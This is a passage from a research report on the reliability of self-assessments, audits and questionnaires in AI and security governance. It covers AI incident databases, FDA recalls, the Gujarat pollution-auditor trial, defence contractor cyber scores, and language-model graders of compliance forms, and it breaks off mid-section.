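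A match is also weak evidence of foresight. Almost half of the valid matches that Allmendinger and colleagues checked rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. A company that listed every possible risk would match every incident. The share of incidents without a match fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, as companies disclosed more kinds of risk. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on a precedent in cybersecurity, where companies' risk disclosures were associated with later breaches. That association weakened after regulators' guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed.

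### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medicine has an official list of AI products that includes those that never went wrong, which most other uses of AI lack. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to the agency's recall records. They used the FDA's public summaries to see whether each device had clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or patient data.

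Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices, or 6.3%. After adjustment for the type of manufacturer, the year and the medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. The researchers suggest that these companies may rush products to market. Another possible explanation is that they sell more units and so have more chances to discover a fault.

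Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled. The raw figures point the same way:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices with no study were recalled at three times the rate of devices with one, and missing information was almost as bad a sign as having no study. If this also holds for questionnaires, a buyer should treat a blank answer much like a no.

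The gap shrank considerably when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% where the information was missing. The estimates overlap widely. For devices with missing information, the adjusted hazard of recall was 1.39 times as high, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect. Product type mattered more. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, against 2.1% of software-only products.

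The adjusted figures may understate the value of a study. Ren and colleagues adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers reported after a device went on sale, but poor testing could lead to a recall by letting those problems through. Their statistical method also shrinks uncertain estimates towards zero, which is sensible with only 43 recalls but makes a moderate effect hard to detect.

A published clinical study is also stronger evidence than a yes on a checklist, because somebody ran a test and described it to a regulator. The amount of detail varies, however. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which supplied the device data, notes that only four of the 13 recalled devices with a clinical study had details of the study's design. A recall shows that a manufacturer noticed a problem and acted on it, so a careless manufacturer might have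 no recalls even if its devices are faulty.

### Matching incidents to legal duties

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports. They looked for evidence that the organisations had met nine requirements from the EU AI Act, a US risk framework and European data protection law. In 77.1% of incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU AI Act requires after a system goes into use.

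The researchers also compared incidents by who had discovered them. Where the organisation's own monitoring had caught the problem, 87.5% of cases complied at least partly with the EU monitoring rule, against 5.3% where outsiders had found it. This gap is weaker evidence for monitoring than it appears, because the two measures overlap. The researchers counted how an incident came to light as one sign that monitoring existed, so incidents caught by internal monitoring were almost bound to score well. Internal monitoring also caught only 24 incidents, which limits the comparison.

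The other figures also need care because they come from a program's keyword search of the reports, and journalists writing about a faulty system rarely mention whether its owner had a monitoring plan. Much of the sample also predates the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, whose monitoring duty applies only to high-risk systems. The 77.1% therefore better reflects what the public can find out about incidents than the share of organisations that broke a rule.

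Even a perfect record of every organisation's monitoring would leave out the systems that had no incident. Finding that 77% of failed systems lacked monitoring would suggest that monitoring makes no difference if 77% of all AI systems lack it, but that it helps a great deal if only 40% do.

### Why incident databases cannot give a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of systems that could have failed. Incident databases supply only the first number. Suppose that a database lists incidents at 100 banks, 40 with an AI certificate and 60 without, and that there are 5,000 banks in all. What this says about certificates depends entirely on how many banks have one:

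| Banks with a certificate | Incident rate with a certificate | Incident rate without |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| 2,000 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 1.3% | 3.0% |

The same 100 incidents could make the certificate look harmful, useless or protective, depending on how common the certificate is. A researcher could in principle count certificate holders, but counting AI systems is much harder because most organisations don't publish a list of the ones they use.

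Counting organisations would not be enough, because some use AI far more than others. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database lists 39 incidents for Tesla, 36 for Facebook and 28 for Google. All three have enormous numbers of customers, so a small company with three incidents could easily be more dangerous per use.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes together how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often each use causes harm, and only the last is about safety. Reporting is especially uneven. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, point out that the press favours surprising or controversial cases, that only a small fraction of the incidents it covers reach the database,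 and that almost all of those come from reports in English. In Allmendinger and colleagues' sample, companies reported fewer than 2% of their own incidents.

It is unclear what counts as one incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. Some of the 2025 entries described harm to many people, and the estimated number of cases was between 10,014 and 110,025. Definitions also differ. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that some databases include near misses, while the EU's legal definition of a serious incident excludes them, and that AI has no widely used system for reporting near misses.

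Mengesha and colleagues suggest comparing trends instead of totals. If recorded harm doubles in a year while use triples, the harm per use has fallen by a third, provided that people report the same proportion of cases in both years. This method can show whether a type of harm is becoming more common, though the researchers recommend giving no answer where the data are too poor. It is less helpful for comparing certified organisations with others, because certification may change how much they report. For example, a bank that sets up an incident log to pass an audit will seem to have more incidents than before.

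Better data would have to come from the organisations that use AI. *Quantifying Automation Risk* recommends that researchers work with them to get their private audit records, including errors that staff caught in time. Insurers could also apply Marsh McLennan's method to AI, since they would know about policyholders both with and without claims. Insurers would need to save each answer with its date and the version of the system it described.

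### Surveys of governance and losses

Surveying 1,000 firms may be a quicker way to get the missing denominator, because the sample would include firms without losses. Researchers could ask each firm whether it has an AI policy, a risk committee and bias tests, and whether AI has caused it any losses. However, the same people would answer both sets of questions, and they may not know about some incidents or may not want to admit them. A manager who falsely claims that the firm tests for bias may also leave out a complaint about bias, and the firm would then appear in the data as well governed and free of incidents.

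Better-run firms also find more of their own problems. Suppose that 10% of firms have an AI incident each year, whatever their governance, and that firms with good monitoring notice 90% of incidents while the others notice 30%. In the survey, 9% of the firms with good monitoring would report an incident, against 3% of the others. Monitoring would appear to triple the risk, even though both groups had incidents at the same rate.

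A survey can mislead just as badly if it ignores the order of events. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms with no AI risk committee, 100 have an incident. Afterwards, 50 of those 100 firms set up a committee, as do 100 of the other 900. A survey would then find that 50 of the 150 firms with a committee had had an incident (33%), compared with 50 of the 850 without one (6%). Firms with a committee would appear nearly six times as likely to have an incident, although every incident happened before any committee existed.

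*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) used data from 243 hospitals to estimate how breaches and compliance affect each other. Among hospitals with mature security operations, breaches lowered perceived compliance, but compliance had no effect on actual security. A simple comparison would have shown more breaches at less compliant hospitals, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that compliance prevents breaches.

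Pye Tait Consulting's survey of Cyber Essentials users suggests that respondents may know little about their losses. About 80% believed that the scheme's controls were helping to reduce their security risks. But of 315 users asked whether they had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage risks from their suppliers, only 8% said yes, 35% said no, and 57% were unsure or found it too difficult to say.

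## Studies that check self-reported answers

Insurers and survey researchers mostly have to trust an organisation's answers. Finding out how many are false requires checking them against what the organisation actually does. Nobody appears to have checked a large sample of AI questionnaires this way, so the best evidence comes from studies of Indian factories and American defence contractors.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

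Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reports the readings to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The written rules are strict. Auditors need recertification every two years, can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

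Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year randomised trial of a different system. They already had reason to think that auditors were inventing some readings, because plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the work at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000.

All 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat took part. The researchers left 240 under the ordinary system and made four changes for the other 233:

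- **Assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they found.
- **Rechecks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

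Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the ordinary system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, with most readings just below it. The colleges found that 59% of the plants were over the limit.

The pattern was similar across all the pollutants:

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
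| Readings within the limit, according to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the recheck | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Minimum share of "compliant" readings that were false | 34% | 8% |

The last row divides the difference by the auditor's figure to give the minimum share of passes that were false. The true share could be higher because auditors may also have reported some clean readings as dirty, which would hide an equal number of false passes. Under the ordinary system, at least a third of passes were false, even though a certified outside auditor had signed them. The reforms cut excess passes by about 80%.

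Advance notice of the audits is unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups, because plants in both groups knew the dates. Some plants may have cleaned up for the day, which would have given even an honest auditor an unusually low reading. The gap also wasn't just a result of the new system attracting more honest audit firms, because some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules.

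About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and in the year before the trial it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Owners who expected an accurate report therefore had good reason to reduce their pollution.

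### Which reforms could work for AI audits

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed, although they have non-experimental evidence that pay for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Rechecks give an auditor little reason to be honest if a reputation for leniency still brings in clients, and a plant can still bribe an auditor who is paid a fixed fee if nobody rechecks the readings.

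Changing who picks and pays the auditor requires some authority over the audited organisations. A regulator that makes AI audits compulsory could assign the auditors and collect the fees, and an industry registry could do the same as a condition of listing, but a single buyer usually can't. Random assignment also requires enough competent auditors. The trial drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, and there may be far fewer that can examine a frontier AI model.

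Rechecks are easiest to apply to AI audits when the answer is a number that a second auditor can recalculate, such as an impact ratio. To repeat the whole bias test at the bank with the loan-scoring model, the auditor would also need the same version of the model, so the bank would have to keep a copy. For an item about whether the bank has a policy, the second auditor would have nothing to measure, and both auditors would read the same document and agree.

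The Gujarat trial tested auditors, but most AI questionnaires don't involve any. The closest equivalent for a self-assessment would be to pick one supplier in five at random, after all of them have answered, and ask for evidence on a few items. Suppliers would then take a greater risk by falsely answering yes, but their systems might not become any safer. Gujarat's regulator punished plants when it learned the truth about them, and a buyer who ignores bad results would give suppliers no such reason to improve.

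### Security scores at American defence contractors

The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, runs a large scheme in which contractors assess their own cybersecurity and inspectors sometimes check the results. The department relies on about 200,000 private companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Companies that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements from the federal standard NIST SP 800-171.

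A contractor that meets every requirement scores 110. Each unmet requirement subtracts points, nearly three on average, so the lowest possible score is −203. According to slides from the Department of Defense's assessment centre, DIBCAC (2020), partial work mostly earns no points, so a half-finished control should usually count as a no. The department's *NIST Requirement Notice* sets out three levels of assessment, starting with the contractor's self-assessment, and links the depth of each to how much confidence readers should have in the result.

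In January 2021, MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The company did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena.

The law firm Foley & Lardner (2025) reports that the consultant found 78% of the required measures missing, or about 86 of the 110. A score of 104 allows at most six missing measures. If little had changed between the two assessments, about 80 of the company's yes answers were false under the scheme's rules, though some of those measures may have been partly in place.

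Foley & Lardner also point out that the settlement does not indicate any breach. The case is therefore evidence about whether answers are true, but not much evidence about whether false answers lead to harm. It came to court because a whistleblower sued on the government's behalf. The whistleblower received $851,000 of the settlement.

False scores can come to light without a whistleblower. Summit 7's *A Perfect SPRS Score Turned Into a $507K Settlement* (2026), a podcast from a security company, describes a contractor that gave itself a perfect 110 and received −170 from government assessors. The contractor paid about three-quarters of the value of its contracts to settle. But settlements show only how far off a false score can be, since a contractor that is wrong by five points is unlikely to end up in court.

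### How often self-scores fail inspection

Government inspections give a rough idea of how common the problem is. For a 2019 audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General selected 26 of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. It assessed only nine of them, because the others had expired contracts, held no relevant information, or kept it on government systems. It then added one contractor whose weaknesses it had found in an earlier audit. According to GAO's summary, the audit found that companies did not consistently implement the requirements. The ten companies were not a statistical sample and are too few to estimate a failure rate.

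John Ellis, an official at the Defense Contract Management Agency, told a panel that only 25% of the companies his agency had assessed over several years complied with the standard, according to PubKGroup's *DCMA Developing CMMC Early Adopter Program*.

The 75% figure does not show how many companies lied, because a company can fail for missing a single requirement even if it truthfully reported that gap. The figure also depends on which companies the agency chose to assess. To measure false answers, the agency would have to publish each company's self-score next to the inspector's score, with the dates of both.

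Many contractors admit to gaps in compliance. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services. They gave themselves an average score of 51, up from 33 a year earlier but far below the 110 for full compliance.

But the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026. The 2026 survey took place in May, and compulsory outside assessments were due to begin in November, so contractors may have started to check their own answers more carefully. MeriTalk (2026) reports from the same survey that 63% of contractors that had been through an outside assessment said they passed first time. A sizeable minority therefore did not, although they had probably prepared for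 it.

### The suspended move to outside assessors

The department had decided years earlier that it needed more than self-assessments. Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) records that in 2019 the department announced a certification scheme "in order to move away from a 'self-attestation' model of security". The scheme has three levels:

| Level | Requirements | Who assesses |
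|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | 110 | The contractor or an accredited outside firm, every three years, depending on the information |
| 3 | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

The Department of War introduced self-assessments in November 2025 and planned to add outside assessments a year later. In July 2026 it suspended the second phase, blaming "prohibitive compliance costs" that it said were driving companies out of defence work (*Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). For now it relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government inspections.

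Cost estimates vary widely. In 2021 the department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites a Small Business Administration estimate that outside certification can cost a small firm up to about $593,800. Part of the gap may be the cost of security itself. The scheme's accreditation body, The Cyber AB (2026), listed a security provider, software licences and a practice assessment among its own largest costs in meeting the standard. A contractor that had truthfully claimed to meet all 110 requirements would already have paid for most of the security work.

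The Cyber AB calls self-assessment "a failed methodology" and argues that nothing can replace an outside check. Its existence depends on outside certification, which is a reason to discount its opinion somewhat, but it plausibly explains how honest staff produce inflated scores. The security staff who run the controls often complete the self-assessment themselves, so every gap they report may look to their managers like a failure in the staff's own work. The Cyber AB also says its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside assessments that followed.

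The same conflict could arise at the bank. If the engineers who built the loan model also answer the questions about bias testing, answering "no" means admitting a shortcoming in their own work. The bank could reduce the pressure to answer "yes" by having its internal auditors complete the questionnaire instead.

Critics of outside certification also have a point, because an outside check can produce its own paperwork. The Cyber AB complains that it had to write documents that did little for its security, some of them to suit the keywords that assessors look for. According to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its review, and over half supported the pause. Its chief information officer wants a scheme that depends less on assessments at a single point in time.

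*RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that by late October the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the scheme's problems. The suspension was still in force on 2 November, according to Agency, a security vendor. The department has judged that the outside checks, as designed, cost too much, but it has not shown that self-assessments have become more accurate.

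### Comparing an organisation's claims with its habits

In one study of AI, *Complying with the EU AI Act*, Walters, Dey and colleagues (2023) tried to detect inflated answers without an inspection. They gave a questionnaire of about 90 questions to 15 organisations while the Act was still a proposal. The answers earned an average of 57% of the available points. Technical documentation scored lowest, at 47%.

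Some questions asked whether respondents agreed with a general statement, such as "My organization identifies and mitigates risks associated with a dataset". Others asked about specific habits, such as how often the organisation did this. Walters and colleagues based a "reflection score" on the ratio between the two. If the bank earned 80% of the points on general statements but only 40% on habits, a simple version of the score would be 2, which would suggest the bank overrated its own practices.

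Walters and colleagues conclude from the average reflection score of 1.0 that the organisations showed good self-awareness, but both numbers in the ratio came from the same respondent and nobody checked either one. A bank that deserved 40% on both but claimed 80% on both would also score 1.0. Errors in opposite directions could also cancel out in the average, since organisations scoring 0.5 and 1.5 would average 1.0.

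The score can therefore detect inconsistent answers, but not consistent exaggeration. It is still an inexpensive way to choose which suppliers to inspect. If a supplier strongly agrees that it manages bias but reports that it seldom tests for it, the buyer can ask why. The organisations behind the 57% figure may also have answered more honestly than a supplier would answer a buyer, because they had no contract to win and the law did not yet apply. The figure can't represent European companies in general, because it comes from 15 organisations, eight of which only answered online.

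### AI systems missing from the list

New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, has twice criticised the city's oversight of these tools. He has separately audited the enforcement of the city's hiring-tool law.

The comptroller's 2023 audit sampled agencies including the police and education departments and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), which covers the follow-up, reports that the city had only partially implemented the recommendations as of April 2026. It still had no complete inventory, and some risk assessments were voluntary, so an agency could leave a tool out of the inventory or list it without assessing its risks.

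A city spokesperson replied that the annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. The higher number may reflect more complete reporting, but agencies may also have been using more tools, and the list could still omit half of them.

An auditor could estimate the gap by comparing the inventory with a second list from another source, such as purchasing records. Suppose the agencies report 60 tools, the purchasing records list 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The agencies have reported 30 of the 50 purchased tools, or 60%. If they report other tools at the same rate, the city has about 100 tools, and 40 are missing from the inventory. The estimate would be too low if expensive tools were more likely to appear on both lists. Free tools that staff started using on their own might appear on neither.

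### When the check itself is wrong

A faulty outside check can be worse than none if people trust it. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) shows how this can happen with audits of AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for models. These audits test whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to. The auditor edits the questions and looks at how the model's score changes. A change in layout should not affect the score, but a change in meaning sometimes should.

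Li and colleagues ran such an audit on two models and five safety benchmarks, and recorded the mistakes in their own software. They sort them into five types:

- **Edits that never reach the model.** One program edited the answer labels, but the scoring program built its questions separately and ignored the edits. On two benchmarks, none of these edits changed what the model saw.
- **Answers that the software can't read.** On one benchmark, the software could interpret only 44% of a model's answers. It marked the other 56% wrong.
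- **The wrong scoring method.** On a benchmark of paired sentences, a simple scoring program would treat the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer.
- **Broken pairs.** If the software separates each question from its edited version when it estimates uncertainty, the margins of error come out too wide.
- **A measure that does not suit the benchmark.** On one bias benchmark, a fair model should give the same answer whichever social group the question mentions. The audit's measure rewarded models for changing their answers, so a low score could mean a bad benchmark or a fair model.

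A tester at the bank could easily make the first mistake. Suppose the tester changes the recorded sex of 1,000 applicants to see whether the loan model's decisions change, but the model reads its data from a different file. Every decision stays the same, so the tester reports that sex has no effect. The bank can then answer yes to the question about bias testing and attach the report.

Li and colleagues propose six checks for sound evidence, and none of the ten combinations of model and benchmark in their study passed all six. None could have passed, because the researchers had not yet implemented two of the checks. Eight of the ten also had a more specific problem, such as an unvalidated scoring method. The study covers a single set of software, so it can't show how common these mistakes are elsewhere. Such mistakes can be hard to notice. While fixing one bug, the researchers introduced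 another, which they found only by inspecting the model's individual outputs.

Checks can be useful even if they are sometimes wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 yes answers are false, and that a checker catches 90% of the false ones but also wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones. The checker rejects 180 answers, and half of those are true, so suppliers need a way to appeal. But only 10 of the 820 answers that pass are false, so the share of false answers falls from 10% to 1.2%.

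A hidden bug that makes every system pass is much more harmful. All 1,000 answers would pass, and the buyer would believe that 1.2% were false when 10% were. Li and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose details such as how many edits reached the model and how many answers the software could read. A buyer could also test the checker directly. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the person paying for a report secretly changes the conditions to see whether the reporter notices. This would be hard with a factory chimney, but the bank could alter a copy of its loan model to reject more applicants from one ethnic group and see whether the auditor finds the problem.

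## Remarks fields and the people or models that read them

An honest supplier can use the remark beside an answer to add what a yes or no leaves out, but the remark is useful only if somebody reads it. Suppose the bank ticks yes to "Do you test the system for bias before release?" The remark "for mortgages only" would limit that answer, because the model also scores car loans. "We compare approval rates by sex, age and ethnic group before every release" would explain it, and "testing begins next year" would contradict it. AI Verify would count one yes in all three cases, because it ignores the elaboration column. Marsh McLennan also left free text out of its comparison with insurance claims.

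### Comments in a public registry

The largest collection of published remarks is in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry, where cloud providers post their answers to a security questionnaire that preceded the AI version. Pape, Paci and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting a Secure Cloud Provider*, analysed questionnaires from 37 providers that used an early version and 189 that used a later one. "Yes" was the most common answer, and on average, half of the answers had a comment.

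Some comments gave the reason for an answer, while others conflicted with it. When asked whether customers could see a document, some providers wrote "Yes, upon request" and others "No, only on request", which describe the same practice. Some providers answered yes to having a control but gave a future starting date, while others in the same position wrote "No, not yet". Several providers that ran their services on Amazon's computers gave different answers about controls that Amazon operated for all of them.

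The form's layout also caused trouble. The early version had one column for the answer and another for an optional comment, but only 17 providers used the columns as intended. Another 44 put everything in a single column, and 11 of those never wrote an explicit yes, no or N/A, so buyers had to work out the answer from the prose. Most providers followed the later version, which had separate columns for yes, no and N/A.

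To compare providers, Pape and colleagues sorted the answers into 16 classes according to the tick and the comment beside it. There are six classes for yes, five for no, three for N/A, one for blank answers and one for unclear ones. They then gave each class a score from 1 to 9. These are the scores for a customer who mainly wants to avoid a breach:

| What the comment does | Yes | No | N/A |
|---|---|---|---|
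| Explains the answer | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| No comment | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| States that the control depends on another company | 8 | 3 | – |
| Irrelevant | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Limits the answer | 6 | – | – |
| Contradicts the answer | 5 | 4 | – |

Blank and unclear answers score 1. Pape and colleagues do not report how many answers fell into each class, so their study can't show how often a comment undermined a yes answer.

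Three experts approved the scores, but the scheme still gives more weight to the yes/no answer than to the comment. Every yes earns at least 5 points and every no at most 4, so "Yes, upon request" scores higher than "No, only on request". Providers also lose points for candour: one that admits its control covers only some systems gets 6, while one with the same gap that leaves the comment blank gets 8. If buyers adopted this scheme, suppliers would soon learn to write less.

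Pape and colleagues offer a second set of scores for customers who mainly want to avoid legal liability after an incident. Most yes answers score 9, because the customer can blame the provider if the answer was false. A comment that limits or contradicts the yes lowers the score even if the comment is true, since a judge might decide that the customer should have noticed it. A blank scores 2 and an honest no only 1, on the reasoning that a no means the customer is certainly not compliant, while a blank leaves room for argument.

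### Choosing between two providers

Pape and colleagues also tested whether people could use the questionnaires to choose a provider. They asked 44 students at three universities to act for a fictional bank that was moving its online services to the cloud. The students received the bank's security requirements and the questionnaires of two real providers, and had 40 minutes to pick the better provider.

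Overall, 68% chose the same provider as two experts, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. With only 44 students, the 95% interval is about 53% to 80%. The largest group, 26 computer science students in Trento, split about evenly, while nearly all of the 18 students in Frankfurt and Southampton agreed with the experts. Most of those 18 were studying cybersecurity, which may have helped, but the groups are too small to be sure.

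The experts were two of the paper's authors, so the 68% measures agreement with the researchers. Nobody tested which provider was actually more secure. The study also compared only one pair of providers, and another pair could have been much easier or harder to tell apart. Pape and colleagues also set out to test whether the comments helped, but they report no separate result for this.

The experiment is more informative about how long the forms take to read. Students took about eight minutes to compare the two providers on 20 questions, so 200 questions would take about 80 minutes. At that pace, a buyer with 20 suppliers would need more than 13 hours to read all the forms once. Few procurement teams will do that for a routine purchase, which is a large part of why automated readers appeal to them.

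### What the people filling in the form struggled with

A remark also depends on what its writer thinks the reader is looking for. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, gave 38 students in a class on AI and society one of three real forms, from the Canadian government, a council of US government technology chiefs, or Microsoft. Teams of three or four played a machine-learning scientist, a product manager and a user representative. They assessed an imaginary video chatbot. For half the teams it conducted job interviews, and for the other half it had no fixed purpose.

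Students complained about both kinds of question. Closed questions hid nuance, and one student could choose only one option when several applied to the product. Open questions allowed more detail, but another student said the quality of the result "depends heavily on the reliability and creativity" of whoever fills in the form. Some students were unsure what to write because they did not know how anyone would review their written answers.

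The forms influenced what the students thought about. Five of those who had used Microsoft's form, which asks about stereotyping explicitly, later listed it among their main concerns, and nobody who had used the other forms did. If the bank's remark on bias testing doesn't mention ethnic groups, the bank may have left them out of the test, or the writer may not have thought to mention them, so a buyer has to ask which is true.

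The Canadian form turns closed answers into a risk score, and many students could not follow the calculation. One suggested letting users go back through a finished draft to see which other choices "would result in a lower score". The student wanted to understand the scoring, but a department could use the same feature to find answers that reduce its duties, since a lower score brings fewer of them.

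Johnson and Heidari call the study preliminary. The students had one 80-minute session, a short description of a fictional product, and none of a real team's inside knowledge. Their difficulty understanding the forms is probably more typical of real users than the particular answers they gave.

### A language model as the reader

The Cloud Security Alliance's automated reader, Valid-AI-ted, is the service behind the badge for a passing questionnaire. The Alliance launched it for cloud providers in June 2025 and extended it to AI questionnaires that November. Reavis (2025), the Alliance's chief executive, announced the service in *Valid-AI-ted*. The main reasons Reavis gave were that the registry held more than 4,000 assessments and that a model could review them all in the same way and return comments within minutes.

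A supplier uploads its questionnaire, and a language model grades the written answers against the Cloud Security Alliance's guidance on how to implement each control. According to Security Today's *Cloud Security Alliance Brings AI-Assisted Auditing to Cloud Computing*, the supplier receives a private report scoring each question and subject area. Buyers see the badge if the supplier passes. At launch, the Alliance let its members resubmit as often as they liked and other suppliers up to ten times. The Alliance's *Submit to the STAR Registry* lists a $595 fee for up to ten scoring attempts within a year, which corporate members do not pay.

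A good language model could do much of the sorting that Pape and colleagues did by hand. It can spot a "yes" with the comment "not yet started", a remark that only repeats the question, or a paragraph about passwords in response to a question about bias. Buyers would otherwise have to find these problems themselves, and a supplier that receives the feedback may correct an honest mistake.

The launch announcement goes further, promising assurance that the supplier carried out its self-assessment "with care and achieved a robust security baseline". Clear and complete answers may well indicate care, but the model receives only the supplier's own account. Reavis hopes to eventually give the service evidence from system settings and audit logs. That would provide a real check on whether, for example, a database is encrypted, but a similar check on the quality of a bias test would be harder to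 arrange.

### What a pass means after several attempts

Repeated attempts make a pass less informative, even if the grader is good. Suppose that 10% of systems are unsafe, and that on any one attempt the grader passes 80% of the questionnaires from safe systems and 20% of those from unsafe ones. Suppose also that each attempt is independent and that every supplier keeps trying until it passes or runs out of attempts:

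| Supplier passed within | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a system with a badge is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 2.7% |
| 3 attempts | 99% | 49% | 2.0 | 5.2% |
| 10 attempts | almost 100% | 89% | 1.1 | 9.0% |

After ten attempts, the badge is hardly better than no badge. With no limit on attempts, every supplier that persisted would eventually pass.

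Real attempts are not independent. A grader will usually give the same text a similar mark, so luck matters less than in the table. But suppliers also get detailed feedback and can rewrite their answers, so their chances should improve with each attempt. They may also be able to practise elsewhere. Reavis writes that makers of compliance software who license the Alliance's controls will get the detailed scoring rubric, and SecurityBrief UK reports that the licence also covers the prompts. If a supplier's own software includes the rubric, the limit of ten attempts does little to restrict that supplier.

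Some suppliers will respond to a low mark by adding the missing control, and they will deserve their later pass. The Alliance encourages this and presents resubmission as a path to improvement. However, rewriting a paragraph takes an hour, while setting up an incident log or monitoring system can take months, and both lead to the same badge. A buyer can ask the supplier for its first report, how many attempts it made, and what it changed between them. If the first report criticised the bank's answer on bias testing and the bank changed only the wording, the later pass is not evidence that its testing improved.

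### Invented justifications at an AI conference

Academic conferences have tried similar checklists under better conditions, since the reader also has the paper being described. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examines 3,124 checklists from EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. Authors answered yes, no or N/A, justified each answer and pointed to the relevant section of their paper. They apparently knew the organisers would publish the answers.

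In the 1,809 checklists from the main track, authors complied more with items on reproducing their results than with items on ethics and effects on society. More than half ignored the question about the potential risks of their work. Publishing the checklists therefore did not ensure that authors took every item seriously, although readers can look up the section an author cites.

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of an automated checklist reader at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors could submit a draft with its 15-item checklist before the deadline. For each item, OpenAI's GPT-4 received the paper, the answer and the justification, and returned comments and a grade. Only the authors saw the results, so a bad grade could not harm their chances of acceptance.

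The assistant flagged at least eight of the 15 items as needing improvement in every one of the 234 submissions. About 70% of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after the trial found the assistant useful. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccurate feedback and 14 mentioned excessive strictness. One author reported that the assistant had treated a thought experiment as a real one.

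Forty authors submitted the same paper twice, which shows how people respond to an automated grader:

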